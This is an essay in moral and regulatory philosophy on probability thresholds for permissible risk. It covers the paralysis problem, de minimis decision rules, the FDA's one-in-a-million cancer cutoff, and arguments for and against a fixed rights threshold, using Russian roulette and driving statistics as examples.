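# Probability thresholds for permissible and wrongful risk

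## Why a right against being put at risk seems to need a limit

Nearly everything people do gives somebody else a small chance of injury or death, and most of it is permissible. Driving to the shops is permissible, for example, even though the driver might kill a pedestrian. Other acts are wrong because they are dangerous, even when nobody gets hurt. Philosophers try to explain the difference, and one natural answer is that an act may be permissible up to some probability of harm, but wrongs the people it endangers beyond that. Safety regulators have used such thresholds for decades. Philosophers have been more sceptical, partly because it is hard to say what should determine the threshold, although having no threshold looks even worse at first sight.

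### Russian roulette on a sleeping person

A risk imposition is an act that gives other people some probability of being harmed by it. Philosophers often use the example of Russian roulette, and Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, gives its simplest version. While Target is asleep, her housemate Shooter comes into the room, points a revolver at her and pulls the trigger. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. If Target found out, she might buy a lock or move out, but those burdens would come from learning about the game rather than from the game itself. If she never finds out, the case is a pure risk imposition, a term that goes back to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson and means that the harm does not occur and the person at risk never learns of the risk.

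Shooter still acted wrongly. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that she also infringed a right, because her act has the marks of an infringement. No amount of pleasure, hers or anyone else's, could justify it. Target or a passer-by could have used force to stop her, even extreme force. And unless she had a strong reason or excuse, the state could legitimately punish her. Smith offers these marks as evidence rather than proof, but they distinguish the case from ordinary bad behaviour such as rudeness, which nobody may use extreme force to stop.

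Target came to no harm, so Shooter must have infringed some right other than the familiar right against being harmed. Some philosophers reply that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because it frustrates a person's desires or diminishes her autonomy. Bowen argues that it is not a harm, or only in a small range of cases, and Smith thinks the reply would just restate the puzzles in other words. The more direct answer is that people have a separate right that others not impose risks of harm on them. McCarthy (1997) named this claim the Risk Thesis and defended it in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. Thomson saw its appeal but rejected it.

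### The problem of paralysis

The Risk Thesis has difficulty with everyday acts. In Smith's example, a man presses down the lever of his toaster, and there is a chance, on the order of one in billions, that this starts a fire that kills his neighbour. A right against all risk covers even a chance this small. It also covers the risks of turning on a stove or driving to work. So if people may never infringe one another's rights, they may do almost nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

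McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, saw that changing the content of the right does not remove the problem. Suppose a person has a right not to have her arm broken, and the question is how risky an act must be before that right rules it out. Adding a second right, against being exposed to the risk of a broken arm, does not help, because we would still have to decide how much risk is too much, and that would be no easier.

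However, an act that infringes a right may arguably still be permissible. McCarthy imagines that he suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to save his life, and that you own plenty of it but are away on holiday. He may take what he needs, but he owes you compensation afterwards, which is hard to explain unless he acted against a right of yours. Philosophers therefore distinguish infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating it, which is acting against it without sufficient justification. McCarthy can then say that the man with the toaster infringes his neighbour's right without violating it, because a very small benefit is enough to justify so slight an infringement.

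Smith answers that paralysis follows even if rights may sometimes be infringed, as long as nobody may infringe another person's right merely for pleasure. Most people accept something like this premise, and it is one of the reasons Shooter's act looked like an infringement. Since toast offers little besides pleasure, anyone who accepts both this premise and the Risk Thesis must give up toast.

Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The paralysis argument*. They argue that because everyday acts have large and unforeseeable long-run consequences, ordinary moral constraints on doing harm would require people to do as little as possible. The toaster example raises the problem without relying on effects in the distant future.

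### How small the risk of a drive is

For driving there are good statistics. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, publishes the number of deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, where one vehicle mile is one vehicle travelling one mile. The latest rate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of November 2026, is 1.02 for the first half of that year. For a ten-mile trip this gives

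10 × 1.02 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000000102

deaths on average, or about one death in 9.8 million such trips. Some crashes kill several people, so the chance that a trip kills anyone at all is a shade lower. The rate for the whole of 2025, in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), was 1.10, which would make it one in 9.1 million. Both figures are averages over the careful and the reckless alike.

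Much of this danger falls on people inside vehicles, often the driver. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, including 17,705 drivers and 8,097 people (22 percent) who were outside any vehicle, most of them on foot. If the same share applies to the ten-mile trip, the chance that it kills a bystander is about one in 44 million.

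Even that is the chance of killing some bystander. If the trip passes 500 pedestrians, all equally exposed, the chance that it kills any given one of them is about one in 22 billion. The 500 is a guess, and a country road would have fewer, but on a busy street the risk to a single stranger is roughly comparable to the risk from the toaster.

One round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver exposes a single person to a one-in-six chance of death. That is about 1.6 million times the chance that the ten-mile trip kills anybody, and nearly four billion times the risk to the given pedestrian.

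Philosophers' figures tend to be looser than this. McCarthy imagines a Sunday drive, taken purely for pleasure, that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. At the current US average, a driver would have to cover some 440 miles to impose that much risk, even if all the danger to bystanders fell on Jones. This doesn't undermine McCarthy's argument, which depends only on the drive being as risky as some version of roulette. But it would matter to someone who proposed a threshold of one in a million on the grounds that ordinary driving carries that much risk.

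### Three places to put the limit

Many thresholds between one in six and one in 22 billion would separate the two cases correctly. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) shows why it is hard to avoid choosing one. He criticizes absolutism about constraints. A constraint is a moral prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when the act would have better consequences than its alternatives, and absolutists believe that some constraints hold whatever the consequences. Huemer's examples include Kant on breaking promises and Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent. But people rarely know for certain what kind of act they are about to perform. Suppose an act has probability p of breaching an absolute constraint. Huemer identifies three things an absolutist could say about it.

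One option is to forbid an act whenever the probability p that it breaches a constraint is above 0. But almost every act has some chance, on anyone's evidence, of breaching almost any constraint. For example, whatever you do today might break a promise you made years ago and forgot. An absolutist about promises would therefore have to count every act as wrong, and an absolutist about punishing the innocent could never allow a court to convict anyone.

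Another option is to forbid the act only when it is certain to cause harm (p = 1) and to judge all other cases by their consequences. Since almost nothing is certain, the constraint would almost never apply. It would not cover, for example, pointing a revolver with bullets in five of its six chambers at someone and pulling the trigger.

The remaining option is a threshold t between 0 and 1. Good enough consequences can make the act permissible if p is below t, but nothing can if p is above t. This at least allows making toast and forbids Russian roulette, but Huemer rejects it too, because risks that are each below t can add up to a risk above it.

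Some absolutists hope to rescue the strictest option by narrowing the constraint. If morality absolutely forbids only intentional harm to the innocent, a driver without that intention seems to run no risk of violating the constraint, since people know their own intentions. Huemer doubts that people know their intentions with certainty, but his more serious objection is that an agent can still be uncertain whether the person harmed is innocent. Suppose an agent could bring about something extremely good by intentionally harming someone who is probably guilty but might be innocent. The absolutist has to choose among the same three answers about how high the probability of innocence may be.

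The difficulty extends beyond strict Kantians, because Huemer's argument applies to any view on which some reason outweighs any amount of some lesser good. One such view is Smith's premise that no amount of pleasure justifies infringing a right, which many people accept even though they would break a promise to save a life.

### Ignoring a risk and forbidding it

"The threshold" for risk can mean either of two things. One is the probability below which a person may leave a risk out of her decision altogether. A risk that small is usually called de minimis. The other is the wrongness threshold, the probability above which imposing a risk infringes a right or is forbidden. A wide band of risks lies between these two thresholds. Nobody may ignore these risks, and anyone who imposes one needs a justification.

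Speeding belongs in the middle band. McCarthy observes that it normally does too little good to be permissible, but that a driver may speed to get a critically injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, though, no amount of good would make it permissible to expose somebody to high levels of radiation. McCarthy himself prefers a sliding scale, on which a greater risk always needs a greater good, and draws no lines between these cases.

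Safety engineers routinely keep the two thresholds separate. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, describe the usual scheme, which divides risks into an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them where risks are tolerable if they are as low as reasonably practicable. Many companies take the boundaries from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained how it makes decisions.

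Confusing the thresholds leads to mistakes in both directions. Huemer's t is a threshold for wrongness, and an act below it still needs good consequences to justify it. Someone who took "below t" to mean "free to ignore" would let a man fire a rifle over a town for fun, provided the risk was below t. The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody may impose a risk that is too large to ignore, which would rule out most medicine and all road transport.

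Two people can also agree on a wrongness threshold but disagree about risks above it. Huemer's absolutist thinks nothing can justify imposing such a risk. Someone who thinks only that rights begin at the threshold would say that the risk infringes a right, but that a strong enough reason can keep the infringement from being a violation.

### Whose risk, and judged when

A probability of harm also depends on whose harm it covers. Individual risk is the probability that a given person comes to harm. Societal risk is the probability that an activity harms at least a given number of people. The two can differ greatly. A single car trip is unlikely to kill anyone, but US road deaths exceeded 32,000 in every year from 2014 to 2025, so the societal risk that American driving kills at least 32,000 people in a year is close to certain.

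In an example that McCarthy adapted from McKerlie, and that Smith retells, a landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm. If he tips it into a river with a million people downstream, each of them faces a one-in-a-million risk, and if those risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is about 63 percent. If the threshold for individual risk is set between one in a million and one in a thousand, using the pond infringes a right and using the river infringes none, even though most people would say that using the river is worse.

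The verdict on a risky act also depends on whether we judge it ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what finally happens to them. Shooter left Target with a one in six chance of dying ex ante, but ex post she did nothing to Target at all. Driving, by contrast, looks worse ex post. Each pedestrian has almost nothing to complain of beforehand, but a few thousand of them end up dead, and a death is a far weightier complaint than the inconvenience of leaving the car at home. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) addresses this problem for contractualists, who hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. The paper defends the ex post perspective as viable, so it has to answer a version of the paralysis objection, that this perspective would prohibit a range of valuable and seemingly permissible activities.

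Almost everyone in this debate would forbid Shooter's game and permit the drive, but they disagree about what makes the difference. They disagree first about whether there is a threshold at all, or whether every risk, however small, must be justified by its benefits. Those who want a threshold must say whether it is fixed or falls as the possible harm grows, a question that Robert Nozick raised in 1974. They must also say whether the probability applies to one act, to a lifetime of such acts or to everything a company does in a year, and whose estimate counts when experts differ. Smith doubts that probability is the right measure. If one bullet is hidden among a hundred thousand six-chamber revolvers and someone picks a revolver at random, the risk to the sleeper drops to one in 600,000, yet pulling the trigger still seems nothing like making toast. Anyone who does settle on a number must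 also explain why it should not be slightly higher or lower.

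## Ignoring very small probabilities: the de minimis view

Most people get into a car without weighing the chance of a fatal accident, which Smith gives as an everyday example of treating a risk as de minimis. The term comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". On the de minimis view, the man with the toaster need not justify the risk to his neighbour, because it is too small to count. Philosophers discuss the view as a rule of rational choice, and government agencies have used versions of it since the 1970s to decide which hazards to regulate.

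### A rule for choosing

On the standard theory of rational choice, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The de minimis rule puts one step before this. The agent fixes a small probability t, crosses out every outcome less probable than t, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and value vᵢ, the act is then worth

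Σ pᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ

where both sums run only over outcomes with a probability of at least t. There are other versions. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, note that some people would only treat tiny risks differently rather than ignore them, and that others set the threshold in terms of expected harm instead of probability.

The best argument for the rule is that without it, remote possibilities can determine a decision. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, collects the standard examples, although he later argues against the rule. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic. You are almost sure that he is lying, so he raises the offer until its size makes up for its improbability, and you settle on 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. You hand over the wallet if you maximise expected value, but keep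 it if you ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

Another example is the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Suppose t is one in a million. The chance that the first head comes on toss 19 is one in 524,288, which is above t, but the chance for toss 20 is one in 1,048,576, which is below t and therefore ignored. Only the first 19 outcomes count, so the game is worth about $19.

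The rule would also help absolutists about constraints. They could ignore the chance that an innocent act breaks some forgotten promise, and still refuse to run a serious risk of breaking one.

### The case for a regulatory cutoff

Regulators have more mundane reasons for ignoring very small risks. Whipple, in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter from the 1980s, pointed out that chemists could by then detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, and that carcinogens were turning out to be common, including in natural foods. An agency that is legally required to regulate all of them, but lacks the money to do so, needs a way to set aside the trivial ones and work on the rest. A cutoff also tells companies in advance what will attract regulation, and gives officials a basis for decisions when science cannot settle whether a low dose does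 any harm. Whipple worried that a cutoff might seem to give formal approval to risks that agencies had so far allowed only for practical reasons.

### Where one in a million came from

The best-known cutoff is a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, and it comes from the wording of a law that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to apply. The law barred the agency from approving animal drugs that cause cancer, unless approved tests found "no residue" of the drug in the meat. But no test can show that nothing is left. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) points out that an exception requiring such proof could never apply, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the tests should be.

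Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, gave a method for calculating a virtually safe dose. They took "virtual safety" to mean a risk of 1 in 100 million, a figure they did not derive from anything. The FDA used this figure in a proposed rule in 1973 and called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative". The final rule of 1977 raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 1 million.

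The agency argued in a further notice in 1979 that the stricter figure had been unduly limiting without doing much for public health. It said that an acceptable risk should not significantly increase human cancer but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that farmers and food companies could use the drugs and additives that Congress meant to allow. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA admitted that it had struggled to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, and said that it took the more cautious figure of 1 in 1 million.

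From 1987, FDA regulations treated a detectable residue as "no residue" if the risk was below a cutoff of 1 in 1 million. The Justice Department objected in 1995 that any detected residue should count as a residue, and the FDA deleted the definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002). The FDA's current regulations still equate a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million in test animals with no significant increase in risk to people.

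Other decisions relied on the same figure. *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited*, a guide for the packaging industry, recounts that the FDA let companies keep decaffeinating coffee with methylene chloride because a risk of at most 1 in 1 million was "effectively no risk". According to the National Academies, the Environmental Protection Agency decided that a risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person but aimed for 1 in 1 million for as many people as possible.

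In *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) looked into the origins of the 10⁻⁶ standard and concluded that it had no scientific or regulatory basis. That goes a little too far, since the FDA gave reasons for it in 1979, but those reasons supported choosing some small number and would have fit several others equally well.

### The Benzene decision

In 1980 the US Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration from 10 parts per million of air to 1 without showing that 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as was feasible. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote for a plurality of the justices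 that OSHA must find a significant risk before setting such a limit.

Stevens denied that this was a "mathematical straitjacket" and offered two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapours containing 2 percent benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line within the millionfold range between them. OSHA has stayed near the upper example. Adler (2007) reports in *Why De Minimis?* that it does not regulate a workplace carcinogen whose lifetime risk is substantially below one in a thousand.

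The two examples are not directly comparable, because one concerns a single drink and the other concerns regular exposure. At Stevens's odds, someone who drank one glass a day for 70 years would have about a one in 39,000 chance of dying from it. If all 340 million Americans drank a glass a day, about 124 of them would die from it each year.

The industry itself estimated in the case that existing benzene levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among some 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is a risk of at most one in 90,000 a year, or one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is 500 times the FDA's cutoff.

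### What the tests have in common

Adler argues that many other regulations have the same structure. He defines a de minimis test as any instruction to determine whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and to let the answer affect the decision. The answer may settle the decision or only determine whether the agency does a full cost-benefit analysis.

The cancer cutoffs fit this definition. So does designing levees for the "100-year flood", the level a river has a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any given year, and ignoring anything larger. Building codes often do the same with earthquakes beyond the 475-year level, and analysts routinely leave out scientific models they consider improbable. Some of these thresholds are not very low. If the chance stays the same every year and the years are independent, the river has a 26 percent chance of exceeding the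 100-year level at least once in 30 years.

### One in a million across a population

A cutoff for individual risk does not limit the number of victims. In *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Whipple considered an annual risk of death of one in a million. If 1,000 people faced that risk, we would expect one death in a thousand years. If all 230 million Americans of the time faced it, we would expect 230 deaths a year, or about 340 with today's population.

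The FDA's figure is for a lifetime rather than a year. If everyone in the United States bore a one-in-a-million lifetime risk from one substance, about 340 of them would get cancer from it, or roughly four a year over 80 years. If the risks were independent, the chance that nobody would get cancer from it would be about 1 in 10¹⁴⁸. A hundred substances at the limit would cause about 34,000 cases. Real totals should be lower, because agencies usually apply the cutoff to people with unusually high exposure. The FDA, for instance, looks at someone who eats more of the food than 90 percent of consumers do.

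### Ignoring a near-certain death

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against the de minimis view on the grounds that a sensible threshold has to depend on how many people bear the risk. A lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10,000 might be negligible in a community of 100 people, where it probably wouldn't kill anyone, but in a world of 10²⁰ people, a risk of one in a trillion would kill 100 million.

Suppose a decision-maker may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death as long as it falls on no more than 10,000 people. Five hundred towns of 10,000 people each consider a chemical that would impose this risk on every resident. In each town, the chance that somebody dies is about 1 percent, and the council correctly follows the rule and ignores the risk. Together, though, the councils have ignored a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of the 5 million residents dies.

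Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that ordinary agents cannot use the obvious remedy, which is to apply the rule to the whole population at once. A regulator would have to work out the chemical's long-run effects on everyone, given all the other chemicals that people will introduce later. If the rule requires this, it no longer saves anyone effort.

This half of the dilemma is weaker. A national agency can't foresee everything, but it can multiply a risk by the number of people exposed, which would be enough to identify the problem in the case of the 500 towns. It could then set a cutoff for the towns low enough to keep the national total small. A harder problem is that the agency would need some idea of how many other small risks the same people face.

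### Dividing up the outcomes

The rule applies to each outcome separately, so it matters what counts as one outcome. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people inside or one with 101. Both commanders ignore probabilities below 0.003.

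Barrington treats killing civilians as infinitely bad, but the example also works with finite values. Let a successful test be worth 10 and each death −1,000. The full calculation gives the same answer for both:

Boris: 0.996 × 10 − 0.004 × 100,000 = −390.04

Doris: 0.996 × 10 − 0.002 × 99,000 − 0.002 × 101,000 = −390.04

Boris cannot ignore a probability of 0.004, so he calls off the test. But Doris faces two bad outcomes, each with a probability of 0.002. She ignores both, values the test at 10, and fires. If a malfunction could hit enough different buildings, she could ignore it however probable it was.

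Barrington uses a third commander, Morris, to argue against the suggestion that the threshold should be lower when there are more outcomes. Morris's missile has a slightly less than 0.003 chance of malfunctioning, which is low enough to ignore, so he may fire it. Someone then offers him a lottery in which he wins one of, say, 1,000 different prizes if the test succeeds. Each prize has a probability of just under 0.001. Unless Morris lowers the threshold below that, he ignores every outcome. If he does lower it, the malfunction counts again and he may not fire, so adding the lottery makes a permissible test impermissible.

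The example of the 500 towns raises the same problem. Somebody across the 500 towns will almost certainly die, but the chance of a death in any given town is 1 percent, and the chance that a given resident dies is one in a million. Whether the risk falls below the threshold depends on which of these probabilities the agency compares with it.

### Differences among ignored risks

Once an agent ignores an outcome, she cannot consider how probable or how bad it is. Barrington describes a clinician who ignores risks below one in 500,000. Her vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical would turn it bright pink and make it a hundred times deadlier. The new risk, one in a million, is still below her threshold, so on this view she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. The same problem arises with a car that would set off all the world's nuclear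 weapons if it hit anyone. If the driver may ignore the chance of hitting someone, driving this car is as permissible as driving a normal one.

Lundgren and Stefánsson describe two playground paints that cost the same and work equally well, but one contains a chemical that could give cancer to a child with a very rare condition. If we ignore that risk completely because it is so small, we have to say the paints are equally good, but the one without the chemical is plainly better.

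A defender could add a tie-breaker that favours an option if it is at least as good as the other in every possible case and better in at least one. This settles the paint case, but not a choice that Barrington describes. A surgeon must choose between two brain implants for depression, and each has a 49.9 percent chance of being the one that suits the patient's genes. There is also a 0.2 percent chance that whichever one she uses will paralyse the patient, but one of the two would still cure the depression in that case. That implant is clearly the better choice, but the tie-breaker doesn't favour it, because the patient's genes may suit the other one.

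The clinician might instead set her threshold between the risks of the two vaccines, so that only the pink one counts as dangerous. But if a third vaccine with a one-in-a-billion risk becomes available, she has to lower the threshold again to distinguish it from the ordinary vaccine, which then counts as dangerous too. If she thinks killing a patient is infinitely bad, she must now rank the ordinary vaccine below giving no vaccine, although she previously ranked it above that and nothing about it has changed.

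### Why probability is not enough

Philosophers have objected since the 1980s that a low probability alone cannot make a risk acceptable. Taking two different one-in-a-million risks may achieve different things and benefit different people, and these critics think regulators should weigh such differences by ethical criteria rather than consider only the probability.

Adler has an example that fits this objection. Someone plays Russian roulette with you, for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. That risk is about the same as the chance that a ten-mile drive kills anybody, and it is a tenth of the FDA's cutoff. If the bomb explodes, the player has surely wronged you. Adler also imagines a polluter whose chemical kills only people with a very rare mutation. If the chemical doesn't benefit its victims, the polluter acts wrongly even though the mutation is rare.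 If it also greatly improves their health while they live, that benefit, rather than the mutation's rarity, may excuse the polluter.

### When a crude cutoff is worth its errors

Adler thinks that a fully rational official who wanted to promote welfare would have no use for a cutoff. If P is the probability of some disaster under a policy, the policy's expected welfare is

P × (expected welfare with the disaster) + (1 − P) × (expected welfare without it)

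As a disaster's probability P gets smaller, the disaster matters proportionally less, but it never suddenly stops mattering. Adler finds no better basis for a cutoff in theories of rights or in the simpler versions of contractarianism, which derives morality from a hypothetical agreement.

Real officials, though, cannot consider every possible outcome. They may do better with a crude test that is sometimes wrong, if it saves enough time and money to make up for its mistakes. Lundgren and Stefánsson themselves say that a cutoff may lead to the same decisions as a full cost-benefit analysis if tiny risks are sufficiently more expensive to remove than larger ones.

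Suppose an agency has 1,000 chemicals to assess. A full study costs $1 million and a quick screen costs $50,000, and the screen shows that 900 of the chemicals pose a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. If the agency screens every chemical and fully studies only the other 100, it spends $150 million instead of $1 billion. If each of the 900 chemicals reaches 100,000 people, they will cause at most 90 cancers. The cutoff is then reasonable, because it saves more than $9 million for each cancer that full studies might have prevented. But if each chemical reaches all 340 million Americans, they could cause 306,000 cancers, and the cutoff is terrible because it saves less than $3,000 for each.

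Adler argues that an agency can't find out exactly how much worse its decisions will be if it takes a shortcut without doing the analysis that the shortcut was meant to avoid. He found no accepted theory of how people with limited time and intelligence should choose their shortcuts, and concluded that some de minimis tests are probably justified but that nobody knows which. He also doubts that these tests keep officials honest, because a risk assessment is much harder to check than a car's speed. The first problem may be easier to solve than he suggests. An agency could, for example, fully study a random sample of the chemicals that passed its screen and use the results to estimate how much harm it was missing.

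This defence only supports cutoffs as a way of saving effort. It does not justify a cutoff for the man with the bomb, who knows exactly what risk he is imposing and would save no effort by ignoring it. Smith would keep a de minimis rule but base it on how abnormal the harm would be. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) also reject this proposal. Barrington would not ignore any outcomes. He suggests calculating an act's total chance of violating a duty, ruling the act out if that chance is too high, and choosing among the remaining acts by expected value. Boris and Doris would then get the same verdict, since each has a 0.004 chance of killing civilians. The threshold would mark the risks that nobody may impose.

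## One fixed probability above which a risk violates rights

Rights theorists have a simple way to set a limit on risk. Everyone, on this view, has a right that others not give her more than a certain probability t of being harmed. Philosophers call this the High Risk Thesis. If P(x) is the probability that an act harms person x, the act infringes her right when

P(x) > t

and not otherwise. Only harm that results from the act counts, so it makes no difference how likely the neighbour's house was to burn down anyway. Nor does it matter how many other people the act endangers, what good it does, or why the agent does it.

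### Why rights theorists want a cutoff

Doody, in *Chance, consent, and COVID-19*, asks whether a right against risk could justify pandemic lockdowns. If A has a right that B not do something, then plausibly B has a duty not to do it, A or the state has some justification for stopping him, and B owes A compensation if he does it anyway. If even the tiniest risk infringed a right, anyone who left the house would have to find and compensate a huge number of people she had very slightly endangered, and the state would always have some justification for confining everyone to their rooms. A probability threshold below which risks infringe no rights would avoid both results.

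A fixed threshold also means that small risks infringe no rights, so rights can remain something that only weighty reasons override. McCarthy, who thinks every risk infringes a right, has to say that wanting toast is reason enough to infringe a neighbour's right. Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for so little.

The thesis can also explain why an ordinary activity becomes wrong when circumstances change. Going to a bar usually puts other people in little danger, but early in the pandemic a customer without symptoms might have been infectious. Doody thinks the risk was then plausibly high enough to infringe rights. If so, closing bars didn't override anybody's right to go to one, because nobody has a right to endanger others that much.

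McCarthy is not persuaded that a fixed threshold is useful, since his sliding scale distinguishes speeding from ordinary driving without classifying risks as high or low.

### A log on the highway

Thomson (1990) discusses the thesis in *The Realm of Rights* but does not accept it. She imagines a man who clears his land by throwing logs about, not caring where they go, and one lands on the highway. A neighbour who walks to work that way every morning sees it in time and is unharmed. If every risk infringes a right, the man has also infringed the rights of people who only sometimes use the road, and even of someone who was in Hong Kong that day, since that person might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Thomson would rather her theory did not imply this. A cutoff would exclude the traveller in Hong Kong, but she asks how high a risk must be to count as high, and whether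 even the regular walker faced a high risk.

She also doubts that the risk from the log has a definite size. The walker might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck, so he didn't risk one particular harm. Doody makes the same point about infection. Suppose t is one in 1,000, and exposure to the virus gives someone a one-in-2,000 chance of each of four outcomes: a mild illness, a long one, a stay in hospital, and death. Each probability is below t, but the chance of suffering any of the four outcomes is one in 500, which is above t. So whether the exposure infringes a right depends on how we divide up the harms, much as the verdict on Doris's missile depended on how she divided up the outcomes.

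A defender can avoid this by counting all injuries and deaths together. The relevant probability is then one in 500, however we describe the illnesses. But the same threshold t then applies to a bruise and a broken neck, although, as Thomson remarks, a one-in-ten chance of a bruise is very different from a one-in-ten chance of death. A defender who dislikes this result must restrict the thesis to grave harms or give up a single value of t.

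Thomson thinks she can explain what is wrong with Russian roulette without appealing to a right against risk. The player acts wrongly because he imposes a high risk of death and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible. She thinks the risk from the log was too small for the same explanation to work, so she appeals to the law against dumping things on highways, which exists partly because the danger would grow if everyone were free to do it. But her account of roulette still depends on the risk being high, and she doesn't say how high it must be, even though she no longer treats that as a question about rights.

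In a 2016 examination of the threshold strategy, the philosopher Sune Holm noted that thresholds are unusual for rights. Property rights, for instance, don't require a minimum value, so stealing a hairpin infringes one just as stealing a car does. Holm defended a right against risk from some objections, but concluded that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to it unless somebody can give an adequate account of the threshold.

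### Song's three ways to justify a high risk

If nothing could justify a risk above t, the thesis would rule out many acts that seem permissible, such as a dangerous operation that the patient wants. In 2019 the philosopher Fei Song proposed a more flexible version, the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis. It also holds that low risks infringe no rights and that high risks do, but it counts a high risk as justified if the person at risk consents, the act prevents a disaster, or the risk is suitably reciprocal.

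In McCarthy's example, researchers may expose a volunteer to radiation but not a stranger, because the volunteer has consented. In ordinary life, it is harder to say who has consented to a risk. Doody describes two people at a bar during the pandemic. One has absorbed so much misinformation that she doesn't realise she is in danger. The other works there and would lose her income if she stayed away. Both chose to be there in some sense, but it isn't obvious that either has given up her right.

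The disaster condition covers emergencies in which there is no time to ask for consent. Suppose engineers can save a city from a flood only by opening a spillway, which gives one farmer downstream a one-in-1,000 chance of drowning. Most people would let them open it. Even Nozick, who came close to treating rights as absolute, left room for infringing them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Anyone who adopts the condition must still say how bad a disaster has to be to qualify.

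Reciprocity matters when people endanger one another and all gain from being allowed to do so. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments, quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that a person's right not to be exposed to risk is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This condition fits drivers who share a road better than it fits someone who never drives, although she too may benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

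Reciprocity alone does not justify imposing a risk. Doody imagines two people who play Russian roulette on each other, each unaware that the other is doing the same. The risks are perfectly reciprocal, but neither person is justified. He suspects that justification depends on what the two people know about their relationship.

All three conditions apply only to risks above t, so they help where the thesis would otherwise be too strict. They don't help with the two best-known objections, which are that the thesis is too lenient about some risks below t.

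### One loaded revolver among 100,000

For the sake of argument, Smith sets t at one in 500,000. Someone then takes 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, one of which has a bullet in one chamber, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The probability that the sleeper dies is

1/100,000 × 1/6 = 1/600,000

which is below t, so the thesis implies that the player infringes no right against risk. With 83,333 revolvers the risk would have been one in 499,998 and he would have infringed one. By adding a single revolver he could have brought it down to one in 500,004 and avoided doing so.

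Smith thinks the number of revolvers makes no such difference, because a game with any number of them has the same signs of a rights infringement that he found in ordinary Russian roulette.

Lowering t does not help. If t were one in a billion, the risk from a player with 170 million revolvers would still be below it. He could add revolvers until the game was exactly as risky as making toast, and then any t that ruled out the game would also rule out making toast.

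Holm replies that the thesis may be right about the sleeper's rights even though the player is blameworthy. The player aims to put someone at risk, whereas making toast does so only as a side effect, and an agent can deserve blame for his reasons even if the act itself is permissible. Doody finds this reply unsatisfying because a bad motive isn't enough to wrong someone. A man who fantasises about playing roulette on the sleeper but never does it has the same ugly desire as the player, yet he hasn't wronged her, or at least not to the same extent.

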